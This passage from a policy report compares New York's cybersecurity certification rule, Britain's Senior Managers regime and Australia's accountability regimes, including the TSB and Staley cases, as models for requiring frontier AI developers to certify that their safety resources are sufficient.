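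Companies did not send DFS any evidence with the form. According to JD Supra, they had to keep the supporting records for five years and document any system that needed material improvement and their plans to fix it. However, a company could not certify if it had failed any requirement that applied to it. The law firm BakerHostetler says this applied no matter how minor the failure was or how quickly the company fixed it.

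Companies had no other form to file. If a company discovered in December that one of its email systems had lacked multi-factor authentication since June, it could either sign a false statement or miss a compulsory filing and risk an investigation.

### Certify or acknowledge

DFS amended the rule in November 2023, after more than a year of drafts and public comments. A company must now either certify that it "materially complied" with the rule during the previous calendar year or file an acknowledgment of noncompliance. The acknowledgment, in effect a qualified certification, must list every section the company did not materially comply with, describe the nature and extent of each failure, and either give a timetable for fixing the failures or confirm that the company has already fixed them.

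Alston & Bird (2023), another law firm, highlighted that both documents now need the signatures of the company's highest-ranking executive and its CISO. If the company has no CISO, the senior officer responsible for cybersecurity signs instead.

The amendment also gives more detail about evidence, requiring a certification to rest on "data and documentation sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate such material compliance", as Paul Hastings quotes it. This evidence can include documents from officers, employees and outside vendors, so supporting certifications could count. The company must still keep the records for five years, and the same duty applies to an acknowledgment. An executive who signs without this evidence has broken the rule even if the company's security is excellent. The requirement is close to a duty to inquire, and DFS can check compliance without proving what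 the executive knew.

The second signature gives the CISO some power, because the chief executive can't submit the certification without it. A CISO who thinks the company has materially failed to comply can refuse to sign. But an acknowledgment needs both signatures too, so if the CISO and chief executive disagree, the company can't properly file either document. The rule has no procedure for resolving this and doesn't protect a CISO who refuses to sign from being fired.

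Companies might also hesitate to acknowledge a failure because they would be admitting a violation in a signed document. Jenner & Block points out that DFS can impose penalties for a single violation, and the rule does not promise leniency to companies that admit one. The admission may be easier to make than under Sarbanes-Oxley because it goes to the regulator rather than to investors, and under Part 500, existing exemptions from public disclosure apply to what companies submit. It is therefore less likely to affect the share price or prompt a lawsuit. It is unclear how often companies file an acknowledgment.

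### What counts as "sufficient"

The duty on resources is in the governance section of the regulation. The current text, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 500.4*, requires a company's senior governing body, normally its board, to oversee how the company manages cybersecurity risk. The board must understand cybersecurity well enough to do this, and may use advisers. It must require management to develop and maintain a cybersecurity programme. It must also regularly review management's reports and confirm that management "has allocated sufficient resources to implement and maintain an effective cybersecurity program".

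The rule does not require the board to file this confirmation separately, so it reaches DFS only through the yearly certification, which covers every section that applies to the company. In effect, the chief executive and the CISO certify that the board confirmed that resources were sufficient, which is weaker than certifying that resources were sufficient. If the board considered the budget in good faith but misjudged it, the two executives could probably still truthfully certify compliance with this part of section 500.4.

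A November 2022 draft would have required the CISO to have adequate authority to manage cybersecurity risks, including the ability to direct sufficient resources to the programme. The final version dropped this requirement and left management to allocate resources and the board to confirm that they are sufficient. That is realistic, since few security chiefs control a company's budget. The CISO must still report to the board in writing at least once a year, including on plans to fix material inadequacies. If the CISO asks in that report for 30 more staff and the board confirms that the existing number is sufficient, DFS could later ask to see how the board reached that view.

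Section 500.4 does not define "sufficient". It sets no minimum share of revenue or ratio of security staff to other employees, and it does not refer to what similar companies spend. The only guide is that the resources are for running an effective programme, which another section requires the company to base on its own risk assessment. To judge whether resources are sufficient, a board would therefore have to start with the risks, work out what programme they require, and estimate its cost.

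Because the company writes the risk assessment, it can reduce the resources it is required to have. Suppose a bank with 12 analysts concludes in its assessment that ten systems need round-the-clock monitoring, at two analysts per system. The bank is eight analysts short. If it revises the assessment so that only six systems need this monitoring, 12 analysts are enough and the board can confirm that resources are sufficient. A frontier developer could do the same by weakening its safety framework.

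DFS guards against this mainly by examining the assessment itself. In August 2026 it fined Order Express, a small money transmitter, $250,000. Orrick's *NYDFS settles with money transmitter for $250K over alleged cybersecurity regulation violations* (2026) explains that the company produced a risk assessment every year, but the assessment covered operational and general technology risks, left out the cybersecurity threats specific to the company, and did not evaluate whether its existing controls were adequate. DFS counted the poor assessment as one violation and the programme built on it as another. A regulator could take the same approach to a safety framework that a developer wrote to fit its budget. However, DFS began investigating only after ransomware had encrypted just over half of the company's servers in September 2022.

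Order Express did not have to meet the duty on resources because its revenue was low enough for a limited exemption, which removes the requirements of section 500.4. Many other companies under Part 500 also have this exemption. Big I New York, an insurance agents' association, reports in *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed* that 92% of its members have it.

Part 500 also comes close to regulating resources, because since 2017 it has required companies to use enough qualified cybersecurity staff to manage their risks. In January 2025 PayPal paid $2 million after DFS found, among other things, that it had not used qualified personnel for key cybersecurity functions. That finding concerned the staff's skills and training, and gaps in those are easier to prove than a shortage of staff.

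The other is Part 504, a related rule on screening transactions for money laundering and sanctions violations, which also requires a yearly statement of compliance. It requires screening programmes to have funding and qualified personnel. In August 2022 Robinhood's cryptocurrency business agreed to pay $30 million after DFS found that its anti-money-laundering programme was understaffed and that its cybersecurity programme had serious gaps. DFS concluded that the company should not have certified compliance with either rule for 2019. This is the nearest New York has come to treating understaffing as grounds for finding a certification improper. But the company had also kept a manual monitoring system that could not handle its volume of transactions, so DFS did not have to base its conclusion on staffing alone.

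It is too early to know how DFS will interpret section 500.4. According to a compliance workbook from Data Science & Engineering Experts (2026), the new governance duties took effect on 1 November 2024. The first full year they covered was 2025, and companies submitted their certifications for that year in April 2026. The orders DFS has announced in 2025 and 2026 mostly concern events between 2019 and 2023. If cases continue to take two to five years, few orders on the resources duty are likely before 2027 or 2028.

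### How false certifications came to light

The problem first came up in the case of Residential Mortgage Services, a mortgage lender based in Maine. In March 2019 an attacker tricked an employee into approving access to her email account, which held applicants' personal data. According to Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments*, the company blocked the intruder and did nothing more. It did not tell DFS or find out whose data the attacker might have seen.

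A year later it certified that it had complied throughout 2019. It did so during a routine DFS examination, according to Regulation Tomorrow, and the examiners discovered the breach in July 2020. The company paid $1.5 million in March 2021 for mishandling the breach and failing to carry out a comprehensive risk assessment.

National Securities Corporation, a brokerage firm with a New York insurance licence, settled the following month for $3 million. It had four cybersecurity incidents between 2018 and 2020, probably all through phishing. According to Akin Gump, DFS considered the company's certification for 2018 false because it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication and had failed to report an incident on time. Alston & Bird describes this as the first announced order to specifically fault a company for a false certification. That suggests DFS treated the signature in the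 Residential Mortgage order as background rather than as a separate violation.

Soon afterwards, two related insurers, First Unum and Paul Revere, settled for $1.8 million. Their case also involved phishing attacks on email accounts without multi-factor authentication. Linklaters told clients that the case showed they should take their yearly certifications seriously.

Healthplex, which sells and administers dental insurance, is a more troubling example because its false certifications spanned four years. It certified on time for every year from 2018 to 2021, and DFS later called all four certifications improper. According to Steptoe, Healthplex had no policy for deleting old customer data from its email system and had not protected web access to email after a software migration in 2021. An attacker got into a mailbox holding more than 100,000 emails. In August 2025 the company agreed to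 pay $2 million and hire an outside auditor.

Two months later, eight car insurers agreed to pay a total of $19 million over cyberattacks in 2021 (Appel, 2025). *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard* lists improper certifications among the violations and classes them as inadequate oversight by executives.

By contrast, accounts of the settlements announced in 2026 with Delta Dental, Order Express, Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper list no charge of false certification. Insurance Journal's *New York Fines Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper $6.75M for Cybersecurity Violations* (2026) reports that Mr. Cooper, a mortgage company, went almost four years without completing a comprehensive risk assessment. If it filed the certifications due in those years, at least one was probably wrong, so the lack of a charge is surprising. DFS may have thought it could settle without the charge and would gain little by adding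 it.

| Company | Settlement | Penalty | Certification faulted? | How DFS learned of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential Mortgage Services | March 2021 | $1.5 million | Apparently not as a separate violation | Routine examination found an unreported breach |
| National Securities | April 2021 | $3 million | Yes, for 2018 | Investigation of breaches |
| First Unum and Paul Revere | May 2021 | $1.8 million | Yes | Investigation of breaches |
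| Robinhood's cryptocurrency business | August 2022 | $30 million, mostly for other failings | Yes, for 2019 | Routine examination |
| Healthplex | August 2025 | $2 million | Yes, for 2018 to 2021 | Investigation of a breach |
| Eight car insurers | October 2025 | $19 million in total | Yes, in at least some cases | Investigation of attacks in 2021 |
| Delta Dental | April 2026 | $2.25 million | None reported | Company reported a breach late |
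| Order Express | August 2026 | $250,000 | None reported | Company reported ransomware |
| Rocket Mortgage | November 2026 | $2 million | None reported | Examination found six unreported incidents |
| Mr. Cooper | November 2026 | $4.75 million | None reported | Company reported a breach |

In most of these cases, the false statement came to light only because someone had broken into the company's systems. DFS found the others through examinations, in which its staff review a company's records whether or not anything has gone wrong. *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties* (LaMantia, 2026) reports that Rocket failed to disclose six incidents between December 2019 and August 2021, and that DFS learned of them only when it examined the company on site in October 2021. DFS doesn't seem to have learned of any problems from the certifications.

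Relying on breaches to expose false certifications would work less well for frontier developers. A hacked email account eventually leads to angry customers and a forensic report, which is how DFS came to read most of these companies' records. Skipped evaluations may lead to nothing comparable, so regulators would have to catch nearly all false statements through routine examinations.

The orders are more encouraging about proving a certification false, which DFS did by pointing to a concrete requirement that the company had not met. Legal summaries of the National Securities order describe the missing controls and late reports, and mention no finding that the signer knew about them. A company's liability apparently doesn't depend on what the signer knew, so DFS avoids the problem that defeated the prosecutors of HealthSouth's chief executive. This approach works because a DFS examiner can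 check whether a login page asks for a second proof of identity. A certification of "sufficient resources" would be harder to disprove because it gives an examiner nothing so definite to check.

### Who paid

The companies paid all of these penalties, and accounts of the orders mention no sanction against any individual who signed. Knowingly filing a false document with a public office is a crime in New York, so an executive who lied could in principle be prosecuted. In practice, the personal consequences of a false certification seem to have been limited to whatever the employer chose to impose.

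DFS has at least tried to make the companies themselves bear the cost. *New York Regulator Issues Second Enforcement Action Under Cyber Rules* (Stern and Lipkowitz, 2021) discussed whether insurance might cover payments like the one in the Residential Mortgage settlement, which that order did not rule out. The National Securities order, a month later, barred the company from claiming the $3 million from its insurer or deducting it from its taxes (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2021). The Delta Dental order of 2026 has similar terms, according to Pillsbury. A resourcing certification could use the same clause to stop a developer from reimbursing an executive's fine, though New York has not yet imposed such a fine.

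False certification doesn't obviously increase the penalty. Among the companies charged with it, National Securities, First Unum and Healthplex paid between $1.8 million and $3 million, and eight car insurers paid an average of about $2.4 million each. Delta Dental, Rocket and Mr. Cooper paid between $2 million and $4.75 million with no reported certification charge. This is only a rough comparison, because the breaches differed greatly in size and each settlement covers several violations. Still, these cases give executives little reason to fear additional consequences from signing a false certification.

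The penalties are also small for large companies. Rocket bought Mr. Cooper for $14.2 billion, about 3,000 times the $4.75 million penalty for a breach that exposed the data of 14.7 million people. New York was acting only for its own residents, though, and other authorities may have imposed further costs. The $250,000 penalty was more serious for Order Express. Data Protection Report (2026) calculates that it was at least 3.3% of the company's yearly revenue. Either amount would be negligible for a large frontier developer.

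### Box-ticking and changes in behaviour

Business groups and their lawyers have criticised the certification. Crowell & Moring warned after the Residential Mortgage case that further incidents would probably expose certifications and risk assessments with little substance behind them. At small companies the signature can become a formality. Big I New York tells its members that anyone who runs both the agency and its cybersecurity should sign the form in both places, in which case the second signature adds no information or independent judgement.

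The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) objected to the amendment on other grounds, arguing that companies that can demonstrate compliance should be protected from liability. It also said regulators should do more than judge the security of companies' systems while criminal gangs and foreign governments attack them. By the Chamber's account, DFS replied that such protections were unnecessary and suggested that companies mostly wanted them to shield noncompliance, but the Chamber said the opposite was true.

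DFS's position makes sense because protecting companies from liability for having complete documents would encourage them to focus on paperwork rather than security. Order Express had a yearly risk assessment and could reasonably have claimed protection under a loose version of the Chamber's proposal. But refusing all protection also makes it riskier to file an acknowledgment. DFS could have protected companies that admit a shortfall and fix it on schedule without protecting those that merely have their paperwork in order. It does consider cooperation and repairs when it sets a penalty, but this gives companies a weaker and less predictable incentive to admit and fix shortfalls.

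The introduction to Part 500 states that senior management must take cybersecurity seriously and be responsible for the company's programme, and it presents the yearly certification as part of that responsibility. The 2023 changes fit this reasoning, since they moved the signature up to the chief executive and required a file of supporting evidence. They also address the complaint about substance, but only if DFS reads the files.

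It is much less clear whether this has changed how companies behave. When DFS finalized the amendment, WilmerHale (2023) expected that some of the new duties might require significant investment, and Debevoise's *A Summary of the Final Amendments to the NYDFS Cyber Rules* (2023) listed cybersecurity budgets among the points for companies to consider. Getting companies to think about their budgets is roughly what a resourcing certification is meant to achieve. But this advice doesn't show that companies spent more, and some of the investment would have paid for specific new requirements, such as wider use of multi-factor authentication, whether or not anyone had to sign a certification.

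The enforcement orders can't settle whether certification leads companies to fix shortages, because they leave out companies that found a shortage and fixed it before signing. They show that certification on its own failed to prevent some basic lapses, in Healthplex's case for four years in a row. All of those certifications were made under the old rule, which required only one signature and gave companies no way to admit a fault.

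The number of acknowledgments filed would be a useful first test of the new rule, but a low number could mean either that most companies comply or that most executives would rather call a failure immaterial than report it. Executives could defend calling a failure immaterial because the rule does not define "materially". DFS could find out which explanation is right by examining a random sample of the companies that certified compliance and counting how many should have filed an acknowledgment.

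Spending, staffing and breach rates would be harder to interpret. Attacks on financial companies have changed a great deal since 2017, and better monitoring can raise the number of breaches a company reports. Researchers could compare companies just above the exemption's revenue limit of $7.5 million a year with those just below it. Exempt companies still certify, but their boards don't have to confirm that resources are sufficient. However, these companies are also exempt from several other requirements, so the board's confirmation might not be the cause of any difference in security spending.

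## Personal accountability of senior bank managers in Britain and Australia

Britain holds senior bankers responsible for their part of the business all year, whereas New York requires a signature every April. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016, each top manager at a bank has a written list of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to keep that area within the rules. In 2023 a regulator used this duty to fine an executive without finding that he had been dishonest or even reckless. Such cases have been rare, though, and most of the evidence that the regime changed behaviour comes from the firms and managers it covers. The government plans to abolish the regime's yearly certificate for less senior staff after firms complained about its cost.

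### Who answers for what

A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It warned that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Two regulators run the regime that followed. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

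The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes a system in which one or both regulators must approve people before they take the most senior jobs, such as chief executive, finance chief or chair of the board. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a single map of all its management and governance arrangements. The firm must assign each compulsory responsibility, including those for its culture, whistleblowing system and outsourcing, to a named senior manager.

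A map of responsibilities like this could be useful at a frontier developer. However, if it made the head of safety responsible for evaluations and the chief technology officer responsible for allocating compute, each could blame the other when evaluations ran short of compute. A rule could prevent this by requiring that responsibility for adequate safety resources be assigned to one person with the authority to provide them.

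To penalise a senior manager for a firm's failure, a regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that area, and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. A 2013 law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016. The regulators' own conduct rule also requires reasonable steps, and managers must take reasonable steps when they delegate.

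The "certification" in the regime's name applies to staff below the top level whose jobs could cause significant harm to the firm or its customers. Their employer must certify every year that each of them is "fit and proper" for the job. The certificate covers the person's honesty and competence, but not whether the team has enough staff or money.

### A standing duty and a yearly signature

Suppose a developer's chief executive truthfully certifies in March that the evaluation team has enough people, and in May moves half of them to a product launch. If the certification covers only staffing on the day of signing, the chief executive can move them back the following February and truthfully sign again. A certification covering the whole year, like New York's, would reveal the shortfall, but only ten months after the move. A standing duty applies in May, when the chief executive decides to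 move the staff.

However, a standing duty doesn't require managers to report on how they have carried it out. A manager can neglect it for years without making a false statement, and the regulator may learn of the neglect only after an accident. British supervisors partly make up for this by asking who is responsible. When the PRA writes to a bank about a serious risk, it increasingly asks the bank to name the senior manager responsible for dealing with it. Sam Woods, who headed the PRA at the time, said in 2018 that it would ask "which senior manager is on the hook" for each of its priorities. This approach needs supervisors who visit regularly and know what to ask, and frontier developers have no equivalent yet. A yearly certification would make someone answer with less supervision.

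### What Carlos Abarca told TSB's board

The best test of "reasonable steps" is the case of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB rented its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB and planned to move it to a new platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known as SABIS, would build and run. Abarca was responsible for the migration and for TSB's relationship with SABIS. He had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB.

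The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes an elaborate system for deciding whether TSB was ready. Executives had to answer a grid of questions and store the evidence in a virtual data room. Outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports. Each executive then signed an attestation that their own function was ready, and the board received the attestations in a 972-page memorandum. The attestations were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS.

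SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, four of which it considered critical. The main events all took place in April 2018.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 April | SABIS asks its critical subcontractors to confirm that they are ready |
| 5 April | SABIS writes to Abarca that it is confident, with some tests unfinished and one subcontractor yet to reply |
| 10 April | The last subcontractor replies; the board meets to decide whether to give up the option of a copy of the Lloyds system |
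| 17 April | SABIS finishes the remaining tests; Abarca signs his attestation |
| 18 April | The board receives the memorandum |
| 20 to 22 April | TSB moves to the new platform |

In his extra paragraph, Abarca told the board that SABIS was prepared. He wrote that SABIS had confirmed it would meet its obligations in time, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He did not attach SABIS's letter, and the board's papers did not include it. The letter and the replies it was based on were partly predictions, and all but one came with a list of unfinished tasks or tests. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter before he signed, and did not check whether SABIS had questioned what its subcontractors told it.

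He also had earlier reasons for doubt. The services that had already moved to the new platform had all run into problems. A report to the board in October 2017 warned that TSB still didn't understand the risks in SABIS's supply chain. SABIS acknowledged a gap in its controls over suppliers and had not fully closed it before the migration.

The new platform began to fail almost immediately. Customers had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking, and all 550 branches were affected. The disruption hit 1.9 million customers and took until December to resolve fully.

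The PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses". It said a reasonable chief information officer would have reassessed SABIS after the early problems, found out how it supervised its subcontractors, and got firmer assurance that the work was finished. An executive can meet this test without acting as the best possible executive would, but must do more than believe what they sign. The test would suit a resourcing certification well. A head of safety who wrote "the evaluation team tells me it has what it needs" would have to show that they had made some effort to check, especially if the team had dropped tests before the previous release.

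In the notice, the PRA also credits Abarca with being instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017 and with cooperating with the investigation. The direct causes of the breakdown were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA found that his failings contributed to the disruption, but if he had made further inquiries of the supplier, SABIS, it might have sent another letter as confident as the first. Those inquiries might have satisfied the rule without revealing the faults.

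The PRA fined Abarca for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly, not for signing the attestation, which it used as evidence of how little he had checked. The law firm Macfarlanes reads the case a little differently, and its *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* describes a direct finding that he should not have given the board assurance in the way he did. On either reading, a signed statement and a standing duty worked well together, because the statement gave investigators a date, a claim and a person, and the duty meant they didn't have to prove that he had lied.

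The PRA started from Abarca's income of about £777,000 in the previous tax year, took 15% of it to reflect the seriousness of the breach, and reduced the resulting £116,600 by 30% because he settled. He paid a small fine of £81,620, about five and a half weeks' income, five years after the migration. TSB had paid £48.65 million to the two regulators, according to Credit Connect's *Former TSB Executive fined over Senior Manager conduct rule breach* (2023).

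The earlier example of a false signature shows the same trade-off. The chance of a penalty was 2%, partly because there was only a 20% chance of proving what the signatory knew. If a reasonable-steps test raised the chance of proof to 60%, the chance of a penalty would triple to 6%. But if the signatory lost only $100,000 instead of $10 million, the expected loss would fall from $200,000 to $6,000. This comparison leaves out damage to the signatory's career, which may matter more than the fine. Even so, a law that makes executives liable for carelessness will do little to deter them if it treats carelessness as a minor matter.

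### The two cases against Jes Staley

Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, was penalised for his own actions, so nobody had to judge whether he had supervised an area of the bank properly. In 2018 regulators fined him £642,430 for trying to discover who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague.

The second case is closer to a false certification. In 2019 Barclays told the FCA, in a letter Staley had approved, that he had not had a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and that their last contact was well before he joined the bank in 2015. The FCA decided in 2023 that Staley had recklessly allowed the letter to mislead the regulator, and in June 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban from senior roles in finance and set the fine at about £1.1 million.

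Emails between the two men showed that the letter was wrong, and Staley plainly knew his own history. A chief executive certifying safety resources will rarely have such direct knowledge, so most cases would be more like Abarca's. Staley's punishment for approving a statement his company made is still a useful precedent. A developer's chief executive shouldn't be able to escape responsibility for a false certification by having a deputy sign it.

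### What the firms told their regulator

The PRA published its evaluation of the regime in December 2020. The evaluation drew on regulatory data, interviews, a survey of the PRA's own supervisors and outside publications, but its best-known results come from a voluntary survey of 140 banks and insurers, of which 120 replied.

Among those who answered, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour. Fewer senior managers, 83%, said it had improved their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues. Nearly all firms said they had built the regime into their ordinary work to some degree, for example through better handovers between managers. Half thought it had made the industry more averse to risk. That could be a drawback at a bank that turns down sound loans, but many people would welcome it at a frontier developer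 deciding when to release a model.

The evaluation itself urges caution about a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates. A bank has little reason to tell its supervisor that an important supervisory tool does nothing. The PRA also sent one half of the survey to the senior manager in charge of implementing the regime and the other half to the unit that did the work, so it was asking people whether their own project had succeeded. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. That seems a lesser problem, since 120 firms can represent 1,500 if they are well chosen and answer frankly. A stronger reason for doubt is that Reid's own interviewees would talk about the regime only anonymously.

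A survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, provides more independent evidence, since the bank employees it questioned had less reason to please the PRA. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. However, the survey had no comparison group, and the population it covered widened over that period. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account, but they were judging their own organisation's tool.

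Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents that led them to cut the bonus of someone responsible, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had any effect beyond that of earlier rules on pay.

### Counting investigations

Official figures give only a partial count of cases. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and December 2020, when 16 were still open and another case was waiting for a tribunal. Most of the finished cases concerned breaches of older standards. Macfarlanes reports that on 27 April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other people under the regime. The two regulators' figures can't be added together, because the PRA's are mostly a running total, the FCA's are a snapshot, and both regulators sometimes investigate the same person.

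An open investigation also may not lead to a penalty. Macfarlanes expected more fines within the following 12 to 24 months. But according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025), when the Treasury asked for views on the regime in 2023, several respondents said regulators had taken very few enforcement actions against individuals. They worried that some senior managers no longer expected to be punished.

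Firms rarely reported their own senior managers either. They must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking a conduct rule. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, who held roughly 7,850 approved roles, or about one notification a year for every 2,200 roles. The PRA called the number modest and planned to remind firms of their duty to notify, though the low number may reflect good conduct.

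The power to approve appointments may have had more effect than these numbers show. In the year to September 2020, firms submitted 1,360 applications to the PRA and withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally refused anyone, but some firms probably withdrew because they expected a refusal. A regulator with the same power over a developer's head of safety could reject someone with no relevant experience, which certification alone could not do. The regulator could not guarantee that the company would give a qualified person enough staff or authority, a problem that research on banks' chief risk officers addresses more directly.

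### Australia and deferred pay

Australia copied much of the British design and added stricter rules on pay. Its Banking Executive Accountability Regime covered the four largest banks from July 2018 and smaller ones from July 2019. Banks registered their top executives with the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), wrote an accountability statement for each, and drew up a map of who was responsible for what. Reasonable steps under the law include proper controls, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and procedures for finding and fixing problems. Abarca's failure to question SABIS would easily fall under the last two.

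Under the pay rules, a large bank had to hold back 60% of its chief executive's variable pay, or 40% of total pay if that was less, for at least four years. If executives failed in their duties, the bank had to cut their variable pay in proportion to the failure. The Financial Accountability Regime replaced these rules for banks in March 2024 and extended to insurers and pension funds a year later. It requires institutions to hold back at least 40% of variable pay for everyone it covers, except those with small bonuses. A separate APRA standard requires large institutions to hold back more of their chief executives' variable pay.

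For a chief executive with a salary of A$2 million and a bonus of A$3 million, the older regime would have held back A$1.8 million, the lesser of 60% of the bonus and 40% of total pay. The newer one requires at least A$1.2 million to be held back. Either amount is a far larger share of a year's pay than Abarca lost, and the bank can withhold it without first winning a case in court.

The weakness is that the employer decides whether to penalise an executive, and a board that pressed for an early release may not want to penalise the one who delivered it. At an AI developer, deferred pay in the form of shares could add to the pressure to release early if executives expect a faster release to raise the share price over the following four years.

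Australian regulators can disqualify executives, but neither regime lets them fine executives simply for breaching an accountability duty. The government proposed personal fines of about A$1 million for the newer regime but later dropped them. Regulators rarely took enforcement action under the older regime. APRA investigated Westpac and its executives after the bank failed to report millions of international transfers, but closed the investigation in 2021 without taking action.

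Both countries introduced their regimes in stages, which gives researchers a way to measure the effects. In Britain, banks joined in March 2016, insurers were fully covered in December 2018, and most other financial firms followed a year later. If the regime reduced misconduct, the fall should have come first at banks. But insurers already had a similar regime for their most senior managers, so they are a poor comparison group for the main duty. In Australia, the largest banks joined a year before the rest, but a public inquiry was questioning their executives about misconduct that year. A fall in misconduct at those banks could be due to the regime or the inquiry.

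### The case that the regime costs too much

The British government wants to halve the regime's burden on firms. Most of the 83 respondents to its 2023 call for evidence were favourable, and over two thirds said the regime had achieved its aims. The complaints were mainly about paperwork and delay. Some regulated firms thought the regulators cared more about process than results, and that this encouraged firms to treat the regime as an overhead.

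The yearly certificates, which about 139,000 people held in June 2025, drew the most criticism. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that a significant majority of the 58 responses to the 2025 consultation favoured removing the requirement from the law. Firms described thousands of repeated assessments, and several said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority of respondents said the system supports a sense of personal responsibility below the top level, and that standards could become uneven without it, particularly at smaller firms.

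These answers fit badly with the 2020 survey, in which 86% of firms said the certificates were mostly or always effective in improving behaviour. The two groups of respondents differ, and a firm can think a rule works but costs too much. Firms were also answering their supervisor in 2020, whereas in 2025 they were answering a government that had already announced it wanted to cut the burden, so both sets of answers should be discounted somewhat.

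In April 2026 the British government decided to remove the certificates from the law, let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval, and leave the details of responsibility statements to the regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority's policy statement *PS12/26* (2026) reports a widespread desire to simplify the regime while keeping its benefits. The first changes did not need new legislation, and most took effect on 24 April, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *PS26/6* (2026). They included adjustments to criminal record checks and to the rule on temporary appointments.

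The regulators proposed a second round on 22 October. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports an FCA estimate that the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year. Even if all of this came from the certificates, it would be about £1,650 a year for each of the 139,000 people. Significantly fewer roles would also face enhanced checks, according to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026).

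Recamara (2026), in *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*, reports that the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers, wants the changes proposed in October to happen sooner. But lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that replacing approval with notification could let unsuitable managers in. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) explains that the changes that need legislation are in the Financial Services and Markets Bill. The bill has passed the House of Lords and was before the Commons on 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

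The British government is keeping senior managers' personal accountability. After ten years, it has judged that this standing duty is worth its cost but that the yearly certificate for 139,000 less senior staff is not. A resourcing certification would need only a few signatories at each developer, so it would cost very little by comparison. It could still become a formality like the British certificate, and a developer that demanded supporting certifications from every team leader would recreate some of the British paperwork.

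Recruitment may be a more serious problem. In 2020, 83% of firms said the regime had not made senior roles hard to fill, but some found it difficult to attract people from technology, where personal accountability to a regulator is less familiar. In 2025, several firms said the regime put off international candidates, particularly Americans. Frontier developers recruit heavily from both groups. A good candidate for head of safety might reasonably refuse to be personally liable for resources that someone else controls, which is another reason to place the duty on whoever sets the budget.

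## Bank risk and compliance officers, their authority and their budgets

Banks have long employed executives to restrain profitable business, so their record is some guide to what a powerful head of safety could achieve at an AI developer. Banks with stronger risk officers and risk committees fared better in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, though this may be because cautious banks were more likely to want them. A senior officer can still have too small a budget. At TD Bank, which pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in 2024, senior executives expected the budget for money-laundering controls to stay flat while the business grew. When such controls fail, US regulators sometimes pursue the officer who ran them, who may not have set the budget.

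### What a chief risk officer does

Each part of a bank sees mainly its own risks. The mortgage department may know what it would lose if house prices fell, and the trading desk may hold securities that would lose value for the same reason, but neither knows the total. The chief risk officer adds up these exposures across the bank, proposes limits on them, challenges managers who want to exceed the limits, and tells the chief executive and the board how large the losses could be. A chief compliance officer does similar work for legal rules, such as those against money laundering. Internal auditors check whether all these controls work.

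Bank risk and compliance officers, like an AI developer's head of safety, don't bring in revenue, and their power varies a great deal. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found that 40% of the large US banking groups they examined had a chief risk officer in 1994. All of them had one by 2008, the worst year of the financial crisis, so having one wasn't enough to prevent heavy losses. Even in 2009, the chief risk officer was among the five highest-paid executives at only 43.5% of the groups.

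### Did banks with stronger risk officers lose less?

Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of the strength of risk management at 72 listed banking groups, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007. It combines six measures: whether the group had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five highest paid, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with finance experience, and whether the committee met more often than average. The index doesn't measure the risk department's staff or budget.

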